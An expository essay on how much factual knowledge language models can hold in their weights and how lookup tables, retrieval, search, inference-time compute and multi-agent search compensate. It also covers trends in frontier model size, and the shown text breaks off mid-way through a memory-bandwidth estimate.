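Noever and McKee (2026) measured how much general knowledge fits in a file small enough for a home computer. In *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, they tested a 9 GB version of Qwen2.5-14B, with its weights rounded to 4 bits each, on all 529,939 clues in an open collection from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, covering 1984 to 2025. The model got 67.0% of the clues right without a search tool, though the scoring rule rejected some correct answers because of their wording.

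They also ran five open models on a balanced sample of 1,384 clues, and used a language model to accept correct answers that the rule had rejected. File sizes marked "about" are estimated from the number of parameters.

| Model, at 4 bits per weight | File size | Clues answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.7 GB | 59.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 5 GB | 67.9% |
| Phi-3-14B | about 8 GB | 58.2% |
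| Qwen2.5-14B | 9 GB | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19 GB | 73.9% |

Among the Qwen models, quadrupling the file size raised the score by 14 points, with most of the gain between the two smaller models. But Llama beat the Qwen model of nearly the same size by 8 points, and Phi-3 came last despite having almost twice as many parameters as Qwen2.5-7B. Noever and McKee attribute Phi-3's low score to its training data, which favour reasoning and code over trivia. At these sizes, training data can matter as much as doubling the number of parameters.

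Memorising the clues explains little of the result. The 14-billion-parameter model correctly answered 65% of the clues broadcast after its training ended, only two percentage points below its overall score, though most of the facts behind those clues were presumably older. The test also measures more than factual knowledge. The model correctly answered 88% of science clues and 87% of clues about places, but only 58% of those that depend on wordplay.

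The file had more than enough room for the answers to all the clues, which would take up 1.3 MB at a generous 20 bits each, or about one part in 7,000 of the file. But it also has to hold everything else the model learned, and the quiz questions are not known in advance. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model from Anthropic, got 95% of a sample of 300 of the newer clues. Noever and McKee did not run Qwen2.5-14B at its original precision, so their results do not show how many of its misses came from rounding.

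## Keeping facts outside the main network: lookup tables, retrieval and search

Developers can keep some facts outside the main network by training large tables that the network reads from when needed, or by giving the model documents and a search engine. These options bear on the last two premises of the argument for a ceiling. Tables make extra parameters cheaper, so parameter counts can grow further. Documents and search supply facts that take up no parameters.

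### Engram, a table of short phrases

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a very large lookup table that DeepSeek trains together with a language model. Its rows hold lists of numbers for short sequences of tokens, such as parts of names and set phrases.

An ordinary transformer needs several layers to identify what a name refers to. In an example Cheng and colleagues cite from earlier research, the network's state at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" corresponds to the country Wales after two layers, to a royal title after four and to Diana only after six. Looking up a stored entry for a familiar sequence leaves more layers for other work.

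At each token, the lookup goes through five steps:

1. It merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, so "Apple" and "apple" count as the same.
2. It takes the last two tokens as one sequence and the last three as another.
3. It turns each sequence into a row number with a hash function, a fixed formula whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input.
4. It repeats this with eight different hash functions for each sequence length, each with its own table, and joins all the rows into one list of numbers.
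5. It multiplies a version of that list by a gate between 0 and 1 and adds the result to the network's state.

Hashing is necessary because there are too many sequences to list. DeepSeek built Engram into V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), V4.1-Flash has 99,092 distinct tokens after merging, which makes 9.8 billion possible pairs and about 970 trillion possible triples. Each of its tables has about 16 million rows, so about 600 possible pairs share each row, though most of those pairs never occur in real text. Two different pairs will almost never share a row in all eight tables, so their combined lists still differ.

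When two unrelated phrases share a row, they have to use the same numbers, so the table can give the network misleading information. *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (2026) describes this risk and gives the most common phrases their own rows, but Chen and colleagues report that this did not reduce prediction error in models of equal size. *TF-Engram* (2026) instead proposes much larger tables on a solid-state drive, with fewer phrases per row.

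The gate decides how much the fetched numbers count:

gate = σ(h · k / √d)

Here h is the network's current state at the token, k is a list of numbers computed from the fetched rows, d is the length of both lists, and σ is the logistic function. When the rows fit the context, h and k point in similar directions and the gate opens. Otherwise it stays nearly shut, which also limits the damage from shared rows. Chen and colleagues recorded V4.1-Flash's gates on the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?" The gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers", so the model drew mainly on the rows for the rare name, and it correctly answered Anthony Burgess.

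### Experts or table rows

Table rows take up storage like any other weights, so Cheng and colleagues measured how much of a fixed parameter budget should go to the table. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters, a tenth of them active per token, and replaced some of the idle experts with table rows while keeping the total and active counts the same. Models of both sizes predicted text best when the table had 20 to 25% of the idle parameters. The gain was small, with the larger model's error falling from 1.7248 to 1.7109. Models with 60% in the table did about as well as models with no table, and larger shares made predictions worse, because rows cannot do the computing that experts do.

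They then trained bigger models on 262 billion tokens each. The two 27B models in the table below each have 26.7 billion parameters, but Engram-27B has 55 experts to choose from in each layer instead of 72, which makes room for 5.7 billion lookup-table parameters. Engram-40B has 12.8 billion more lookup-table parameters than Engram-27B. All three models use 3.8 billion parameters per token.

| Test | Experts only, 27B | Engram-27B | Engram-40B |
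|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (many obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |

At equal size, the table improved reasoning more than recall of rare facts. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the table freeing layers for other work. Layer 5 of Engram-27B resembled roughly layer 12 of the model without a table. Recall of rare facts, measured by PopQA, rose by 0.2 points, which suggests that rows store such facts about as densely as experts do. Recalling more of them took more rows, as in Engram-40B, though the extra rows added no arithmetic per token.

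Switching the table off, however, seems to lower scores on tests of facts much more than scores on other tests. Without its table, Engram-27B kept 29 to 44% of its scores on tests of facts, but 81 to 93% of its scores on reading comprehension. Chen and colleagues switched off the tables in released models by setting every row to zero. V4.1-Flash's PopQA score dropped from 52.4 to 15.6, while its score on CMMLU, a set of Chinese exam questions, dropped only from 89.5 to 81.4. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has a smaller table, dropped from 39.6 to 26.7 on PopQA.

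These drops show where a model stores facts when it has a table, but not how many it would have learned if it had trained without one. The 27B comparison suggests that it would have stored most of them in its experts. Removing the table also disrupts a network that trained with it throughout.

Chen and colleagues also rounded V4.1-Flash's table to about 1 bit per number. Its score fell by 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of PopQA's subjects and by 1.5 on the most popular quarter, so coarse rounding harms rare facts first, at least in a table. At about 3 bits per number, the model scored 52.2, almost the same as at 8 bits.

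### Why table parameters are cheaper

A router needs the network's current state to pick experts, so all the experts have to be quickly accessible, usually in the fast memory on the chips that run the model. Engram's row numbers depend only on the text, so the computer can work them out early and fetch the rows from its ordinary memory while the chip is still running the first layers. When Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory, the model ran less than 3% slower.

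V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion in its table, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The table has about 27% of the idle parameters, close to the best share in the small experiments. The report rates the base model's world knowledge as comparable to V4 Pro's with a third of the parameters, but that fraction leaves out the table. With the table, V4.1-Flash has 748 billion parameters, 47% of V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion. This is still a large saving, though more and better training text may account for part of it. DeepSeek (2026) is phasing out V4 Pro and moving its users to V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro is ready.

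### Memory blocks sorted by topic

Unlike Engram, which fetches different rows at every token, a design from Apple loads one set of extra weights for a whole question. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups by similarity, divided each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this down to a fourth level. A group can have its own block of weights. For each question, the system finds the closest group at the top level, then the closest group within that one, and so on. It loads the blocks along this path into a small core model.

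Their smallest core has 160 million parameters and uses blocks at three levels. The sizes below follow from their settings.

| Level | Groups | Parameters in each block | Parameters in all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 13.7 million | 0.2 billion |
| 2 | 256 | 3.4 million | 0.9 billion |
| 3 | 4,096 | 0.9 million | 3.5 billion |
| Total | | 18 million loaded | 4.6 billion stored |

The blocks raised the core's average on seven tests of specific knowledge from 34.1% to 40.3%. An ordinary model with 410 million parameters scored 40.9%. The core scored 35.7% with an equally large block that was the same for every question, so some of the gain came from additional training.

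The gain was greatest for facts that rarely appear in the training text. Pouransari and colleagues tested models on the atomic numbers of the chemical elements, grouping the elements by how often the training text mentions them. On the rarest fifth, a core with 1.4 billion parameters got 17% right without blocks and 83% with them. They attribute this to the fact that only documents on related topics change a block during training, so unrelated text is less likely to overwrite what it holds. In another test, with a 410-million-parameter core, accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20% when they made the best-matching sixteenth of the blocks unavailable.

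These designs reduce the fast memory a model needs, but not its total number of parameters. The smallest core and its blocks have 4.8 billion parameters in total, about 12 times as many as the ordinary model with nearly the same score. Fast memory has to hold only 178 million of those parameters while the model answers, and the rest can stay in ordinary memory or on a drive. For the 1.4-billion-parameter core, choosing, loading and using the blocks made a 40-token answer about 5% slower. Apple's blocks and Engram's rows are still subject to the limit of a few bits per parameter, but developers can use many more of them because most can stay outside fast memory.

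### A terabyte of text

Documents on a disk need no model parameters. A terabyte of plain English text is about 167 billion words at six bytes each. Nobody knows how many bits of fact it contains, but Allen-Zhu and Li's judgement about Wikipedia and textbooks works out to less than 0.7 bits per word. At 0.7, the terabyte would contain 117 billion bits, and a model storing 2 bits per parameter would need 58 billion parameters to hold them.

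At 16 bits each, those parameters take up 117 GB, less than the text does, because the weights store the facts without the wording. But the fast memory on AI chips costs hundreds of times as much per gigabyte as a hard disk, so storing the text is much cheaper, even with a search index several times its size.

Training a model to memorize the facts is even more expensive. To store 2 bits per parameter, the model must see each fact about 1,000 times. If each fact appeared once in the terabyte, the model would have to train on the text 1,000 times, or about 220 trillion tokens. That is about five times the 45 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V4.1-Flash. The disk needs only one copy of the text, and anyone can correct a fact by editing a line.

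Using facts stored in the weights takes less computation, though, because a model has to read retrieved text again for every question. In a comparison by Pouransari and colleagues, adding retrieved passages to the question increased computation by a factor of 1.7 to 2.3, while memory blocks increased it by about 10%. It therefore makes sense to keep frequently needed facts in the weights and rarely needed ones on disk.

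The same comparison shows that the choice of documents matters more than their number. The 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 46.9% on specific knowledge without help. Adding passages from a 70-terabyte store of the web pages it had trained on lowered this to 46.1%, while passages from 21 GB of Wikipedia raised it to 49.2%. Memory blocks did best, at 52.4%. Combining Wikipedia and memory blocks worked better than using either alone. The 410-million-parameter model scored 41.6% with Wikipedia, 44.5% with blocks and 45.7% with both. These models were small and had not been trained to use retrieved text, so a better retrieval system would probably have scored higher.

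### The same models with and without search

Commercial models can search the web while they answer. *Look It Up* (2025) compared the same models with their built-in search switched on and off. Its figures cover only the questions on which the model chose to search.

| | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 607 | 681 |
| Right without search | 40% | 36% |
| Right with search | 76% | 74% |
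| Wrong without search, right with it | 246 | 295 |
| Right without search, wrong with it | 26 | 33 |
| Wrong both times | 117 | 143 |

Search roughly doubled the number of correct answers, but the models still got a quarter of the questions wrong. Some of these were questions they had answered correctly without search. GPT-5 mini got 11% of such questions wrong after searching, and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 14% wrong. The rates for the larger GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were only slightly lower, at 9% and 12%. Part of the gain from search presumably comes from facts that the models had encoded but could not recall, so the gain overstates how much was missing from the weights.

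How many errors remain when models can use search or other tools depends on the questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a corrected version of SimpleQA, reports nearly perfect scores with tools, and therefore recommends the test only for measuring knowledge stored in a model's weights. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) asks about recent news, which no model can have learned in training. Switching search off lowered scores by 17 to 74.5 points, but even with search, Gemini 3 Pro answered only 60.5% of the human-checked questions correctly.

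How much search helps also depends on the model using it. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) gave two open models of similar size the same search tool for a French quiz. With it, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B rose from 47% to 79%, while the older Llama 3.1 8B rose from 51% to 63%. The paper suggests that the newer model writes better queries. A model doesn't need to search more often to score higher. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), where every model uses the same search engine, the top scorer, Gemini 3 Pro, made fewer searches on average than other leading models.

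### Training a model to search

Models usually learn to search only after pretraining. *Search From the Start* (Ponkshe, Je and colleagues, 2026) taught a model to search during pretraining. A helper model inserted search queries into the training documents at points where a fact was about to appear, for example just before a date of birth. The researchers ran each query on a collection of 134 million web documents and pasted the results into the text. They trained the model to predict the original text and the queries but not the results, so it learned to ask for facts and use them without being trained to memorise the pasted text.

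When both could use search, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained this way matched or beat an ordinarily trained 3.3-billion-parameter model on factual questions. A 400-million-parameter model trained this way and given search beat SmolLM3, an open 3-billion-parameter model without search, after about 6,700 times less pretraining computation. The developers of HRM-Text suggested a similar approach, pairing a compact reasoning model with an outside store of knowledge.

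The search-trained models did worse than ordinary models when they had to answer from memory, and they followed false documents more readily. For example, if the researchers gave both kinds of model a text saying that Einstein was born in 1889 instead of 1879, the search-trained model shifted further towards the wrong year.

Training on better documents made the model more dependent on search results. Ponkshe and colleagues trained one small model on search results that always contained the exact answer. Its perplexity on new text (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 5.0 with results of that quality and 10.2 without them, compared with 7.4 and 8.0 for the standard search-trained model. With realistic search results, the model trained on perfect ones answered 9.7% of single-fact questions correctly, and the standard one answered 12.2%.

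Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, found the same trade-off in existing models. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were from the right field. Models trained with more relevant documents later did better when given helpful documents, but worse when given misleading documents or none.

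They then repeated the fine-tuning while changing only some of the weights. Changing only the MLPs made the models perform better without documents, while changing only the attention weights made them better at using helpful documents but easier to mislead.

The effect also appears when the only extra information is a longer stretch of the same book. Uzunoglu and colleagues pretrained models of up to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of books, varying how much text the model could see at once from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Scores on questions asked without documents peaked when the model saw about 2,048 tokens at once and declined beyond that. A model that sees more text can always ignore the extra, so the minimum information its weights need for a given accuracy can stay the same or fall, but not rise. Training can therefore store less in the weights but doesn't have to, and the experiments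 suggest that it does store less. Whether this holds for models a thousand times larger is unknown.

### What still has to be in the weights

A model needs some knowledge to search. A doctor looks up an interaction between two drugs only after suspecting one, and a mathematician can't search for a theorem without some idea of what it says. Ponkshe and colleagues tested part of this by replacing their models' queries with those of a stronger model. The ordinarily trained models gained more from the better queries than the search-trained ones did, so poor queries had been limiting their performance. With identical queries, the search-trained models still did better at 400 million and 1.4 billion parameters, but the ordinarily trained model did better at 3.3 billion. They suggest that larger models benefit from stronger stored knowledge and better reasoning about what they read.

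Judging sources also takes knowledge. If a document says Einstein was born in 1889, a model that knows he published a famous paper in 1905 can notice that he would have been only 16. A model that relies on the document alone has nothing to check the date against.

Lookups also take time. A fetch from an Engram table takes almost none, but a web search means waiting for a server and reading the results. If each search took two seconds, a 50-sentence answer with one search per sentence would take 100 seconds longer. Much of the knowledge behind fluent writing, such as idioms, spellings and which word usually follows another, is needed at every token, so searching the web for it would be far too slow.

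Facts that a model has to combine may be the hardest to replace with retrieval. V4.1-Flash can take in a million tokens at once, or about 50,000 facts at 20 tokens each, while the weights of a large model may hold billions. A new idea often connects two facts that nobody has put together before. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs, and no search engine can find a useful pair without some hint of which two facts to look up. Facts in the weights may influence each other without being looked up, although a model often fails to recall even what it has stored.

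The evidence for this last argument is thin. In Ponkshe and colleagues' tests, a model trained on much shorter search results scored a third lower on questions about one fact (8.2% instead of 12.2%) and five sixths lower on questions that combine several (0.9% instead of 5.7%). So combining outside facts seems more fragile than finding one. But the model was also trained with about half the computation, and the scores were low throughout.

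*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the model matches leading closed models on standard tests of agents, including everyday programming, but trails much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. This hints that the larger models do better because their weights hold more knowledge, but they were also trained differently, so the gap may have other causes.

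## Computation at answer time in place of size

A model can also make up for being small by computing more before it answers. This inference compute adds no parameters, so, like search, it counts against the argument's fifth premise, that nothing outside the weights can substitute for what they do not hold. A developer can use it by letting the model reason longer, by having it try a problem many times and keeping an answer that passes a check, or by having many copies work together as agents that use tools and message each other.

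Longer reasoning helps models recall facts they have stored and work through problems in steps. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimates that an ordinary model would need about ten times the training compute to match a model of similar scale trained to reason on GPQA and two sets of competition mathematics. Ruiloba Portilla wrote the study on a fellowship at MIRI, an institute that wants governments to limit training compute.

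### Many attempts and a checker

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4%. If a program can recognise a right answer, as a proof checker can, running 100 attempts and returning one that passes the check raises the success rate from 5% to 99.4%.

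Repetition helps much less with a fact that the model never stored. If the model has to guess a museum's founding year from 500 plausible years, it has an 18% chance of guessing correctly at least once in 100 tries. If it has to guess a name from 160 million, the chance is less than one in a million. In general, n checked attempts can supply about log₂ n bits of information. A hundred attempts supply nearly 7 bits, and each further bit requires twice as many attempts.

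Facts are also hard to check without already having them. A proof checker can confirm a proof it has never seen, but a program can confirm a founding year only from a source that contains it, and a system with that source could read the answer there.

Even on problems with checkable answers, the simple formula is too optimistic, because problems differ in difficulty. For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), the research group Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on 290 hard mathematics problems 32 times. It also graded 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web. The table gives the share of problems each model solved at least once.

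| Attempts | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent | If every problem had a 29% chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% | 29% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% | 50% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% | 75% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% | 94% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% | 99.6% |
| 32 | 46% | not run | almost 100% |

Each doubling added less than the one before, and Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. Epoch AI then picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. GPT-5 solved none of them.

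Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula gives an upper bound whenever success rates vary between problems. If GPT-5 had a 58% chance of solving each problem in half the set and no chance on the rest, it would score 29% on one attempt and never pass 50%, however often it tried. Real success rates are more spread out, so the score rises more slowly with repeated attempts, but it still cannot exceed the share of problems that the model has some chance of solving.

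ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model in Epoch AI's collection of runs had solved, while 32 runs of GPT-5 added only one. Some of the problems require obscure knowledge, and ChatGPT Agent was the only model with a search tool. It probably solved the additional problems by looking up knowledge that repeated runs could not supply.

More recent models show the same mixture of easy and hard tasks. *CUA-SWE* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of the benchmark's 29 game-development tasks on the first attempt, 17 within two attempts and 18 within three. It solved 10 tasks in all three attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved only one in all three.

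### Picking an answer without a reliable checker

Most questions have no automatic way to check an answer. A system can instead sample many answers from the model and return the most common one, but this works only if that answer is right. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a question 20% of the time and one wrong answer 30% of the time. A vote among 1,000 attempts will almost never be right, so the extra computation gives a worse result than a single attempt.

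Bay and Yearick measured the gap between producing a right answer and selecting it. They had a Llama model with 1 billion parameters attempt each of 500 competition problems 256 times. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. At least one attempt was right for 88% of the problems, but voting picked the right answer for only 45%, and its accuracy barely improved after 64 attempts. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found that going from 8 attempts to 16 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 60% to 69%, while the share for which the system selected a right answer stayed at 38%.

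A checker that makes mistakes causes a similar problem. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right 5% of the time, 84% of the accepted answers are right. If the model is right 0.5% of the time, only a third are, and more attempts do not change that proportion. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work that found this limit in programming, where wrong code can pass the tests and the best number of attempts is often small.

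### Exchange rates

Ruiloba Portilla estimated how much inference compute replaces a given amount of training compute. He or she grouped models from published test runs by estimated training compute and averaged the ten best scores at each level of output tokens. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations needed 111,300 tokens over the test, and models trained with a tenth as many needed 1.6 million. The second group therefore needed 14 times as many tokens, although Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. Both factors are within the range of 10 to 100 that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated earlier.

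However, the smaller model uses less arithmetic per token. If developers split a tenfold increase in training compute evenly between a larger model and more text, the model grows about 3.2-fold. The smaller model then uses about a third as much arithmetic per token, so writing 14 times as many tokens takes about 4.5 times as much arithmetic in total.

This rate holds only over a limited range. In every half-year period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, the best scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at every token count. Some ceilings may come from the test's rules, a risk that *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) stresses. GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath under Epoch AI's usual limit of 100,000 tokens per problem, and 29% with ten times that limit.

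Two open OpenAI models, released on the same day, allow a more direct comparison of size. gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion parameters, while gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion and used nine times as much compute in training. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller model. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. These gains are estimated from only two settings per model, but the pattern makes sense if extra reasoning mainly helps with tasks a model can nearly do already.

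*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2024 experiments by Snell and colleagues in which smaller models with well-allocated inference compute beat larger ones on difficult reasoning tasks. Such results depend on the smaller model solving a useful share of the problems to begin with, and *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) warns against reading them as a general conversion factor between inference compute and model size.

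Extra compute appears to raise scores much more when it is used for inference than for reinforcement learning. The philosopher Toby Ord compared the two using OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model. On the AIME mathematics exam, 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) treats this figure with caution because the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and because better training methods can steepen the curve. Reinforcement learning was a small part of total training cost at the time, so this rate does not conflict with Ruiloba Portilla's.

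Longer reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, the best scores decline past a certain number of tokens, but the data compare different models, and a weak model may write more than a strong one. Comparing a model with itself gives better evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lower on Li's test when it could think first, but the two gpt-oss models usually scored higher when they reasoned longer.

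### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Agents in a team can build on each other's partial results. Suppose a proof has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. A single attempt at the whole proof has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success. If the agents can check each step and pass on the correct ones, a step takes two tries on average and the whole proof about 20. Studies cited in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that results also depend on how diverse the agents are and on the software that coordinates them. Similarly, on a set of visual puzzles, *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) found more to gain from varied starting ideas than from extra samples at a later stage.

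In September 2026 OpenAI used a team of this kind on one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math questions with a prize of $1 million each. The problem is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The agents proved that the equations allow this when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

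OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the search. Some groups of agents tried to prove the statement and others tried to disprove it, while still others worked on other problems. Nearly 100 agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later it collected the groups' most useful ideas and passed them on in new prompts. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start.

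The Navier–Stokes work used 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or about 100 years of agent time. Together they used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages, roughly 13 million tokens and 270 messages per agent. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step.

In the 100-attempt calculation, the proof checker sorted good attempts from bad. OpenAI does not mention using Lean that way here, and describes the Lean work as coming after the search. The agents could run code, but they presumably had to judge many of each other's arguments themselves. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the checker gave mathematicians confidence in the proof. With a sound checker, thousands of agents can make mistakes along the way without those mistakes reaching the final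 result.

The case is much weaker evidence about model size. OpenAI has not published the size of the model, which it calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also switched to a further-trained version partway through. Without a comparison in which GPT-6 Astra or a smaller model gets the same tools, agents and tokens, nobody can say how much of the success came from the search and how much from the weights. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, so the mathematics they used may not all have come from the weights.

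OpenAI started the effort after hearing a rumour that others had solved two of the prize problems. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has questioned whether the effort drew on unpublished work he did with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, according to *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI says it did not see that work.

### Price, delay and the base model

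Developers pay for training once and can spread the cost over all their users, but they pay for inference on every answer. OpenAI executives told reporters that the Navier–Stokes search cost "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens the agents used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's list prices (Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*). The Navier–Stokes share of that would be about $6.5 million.

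Other results have been much cheaper. OpenAI said it spent less than $2,000 on each of ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, points out that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried without success. If it solved one in ten of the problems it tried, each solution would have cost up to $20,000.

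The choice between training a larger model and using more computation per answer depends on how many answers people want. Suppose the larger model costs $900 million more to train and 1 cent per answer, while the smaller one uses 4.5 times as much arithmetic per answer and costs 4.5 cents. The smaller model is cheaper overall for the first 26 billion answers or so. A service that gives a billion answers a day would pass that point in less than a month, but for a question that one person asks once, extra inference is far cheaper. The prices for any given level of capability fall quickly.

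Some of the growth in spending comes from larger tasks, which need more tokens just as they take people more time, and does not substitute for size. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* suggests comparing a model's cost on a task with what a person would charge for it. If the ratio stays constant as tasks get longer, the model is doing more work at the same relative price.

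Long reasoning also takes time, because each token depends on the ones before it. At 50 tokens a second, 30,000 tokens take ten minutes. A hundred separate 300-token attempts use the same number of tokens but take six seconds if enough chips are free to run them in parallel.

The number of attempts needed to solve a problem depends heavily on the base model. In an example from Epoch AI, a model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it. By the same arithmetic, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time would need about six. A small model may lack some skills altogether, in which case no number of attempts will help. Ruiloba Portilla cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that models below a critical size cannot learn rare, complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks use up their capacity.

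## How large models can grow and whether gains have slowed

Extra computation at answer time works best on a strong base model, and adding parameters is one way to make a base model stronger. The fourth premise of the argument for a ceiling is that parameter counts cannot keep growing. The largest models grew a great deal, shrank for a while around 2024, and then grew again.

### How model sizes have changed

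OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018, and GPT-3 had 175 billion two years later. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had about 1.8 trillion according to reports that OpenAI has never confirmed. If the trend had continued, the largest models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. But Erdil (2024) estimated in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that the leading models had become roughly ten times smaller than GPT-4.

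Erdil estimated GPT-4o's size from its speed and price, since larger models are slower and cost more to run. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 100 to 150 tokens a second and cost $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo wrote at most about 55 tokens a second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil compared these figures with a model of what it would cost to run GPT-4, or smaller versions of it, on chips that rent for $3 an hour. The comparison suggested that GPT-4o has about 200 billion parameters, roughly an eighth as many as GPT-4. The estimate depends on OpenAI's profit margin and could be off by a factor of two.

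| Model | Released | Parameters | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | Published |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | Unofficial reports |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About 200 billion | Estimate |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | About 400 billion | Estimate |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | Published |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1 trillion | Published |
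| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | Published |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | About 10 trillion | Estimate |

Erdil gives several reasons why models shrank. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget can choose a larger model or more text. Early research recommended more parameters for each token than later research did. Once ChatGPT became popular, the cost of answering users also mattered more. Developers therefore trained small models on far more text than would have minimised training compute, and distilled large models into smaller ones. Reasoning models write many tokens before they answer, which made speed even more valuable.

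Model sizes then grew again. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has four times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B. For closed models there are only estimates, and they differ. Li's estimate for GPT-5.5, based on factual questions, ranges from 1 trillion to more than 10 trillion parameters depending on the scoring rule. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, has said that Grok 4.20 has only 500 billion and guessed that Anthropic's Opus models have about 5 trillion. The table's figure for Fable 5 is inferred from chips and training budgets.

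### Memory, compute and text

To answer quickly, a model needs its weights in the fast memory on AI chips. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small fraction of its weights per token for any one request, but a server handles many requests at once, and together these requests use nearly all the weights. The chips must therefore read almost the whole model for each round of tokens, so their reading speed limits how quickly the model can answer.

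A forecast posted on an online forum in 2026 uses this to estimate the largest practical model for each year from 2023 to 2031. It assumes that users want up to 80 tokens a second and that the model triples its speed by drafting several tokens ahead. That leaves 37.5 milliseconds for each pass through the weights. Half the memory holds weights at 4 bits each, and the other half holds working notes on the users' conversations. If the model is spread over N racks that work one after another, then

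time per pass = (N + 1) × t / 2

where t is the time the chips need to read all their fast memory once. A request waits for every rack to read its weights, which takes N × t / 2. It also waits for its own share of the notes on each rack, which adds up to t / 2.

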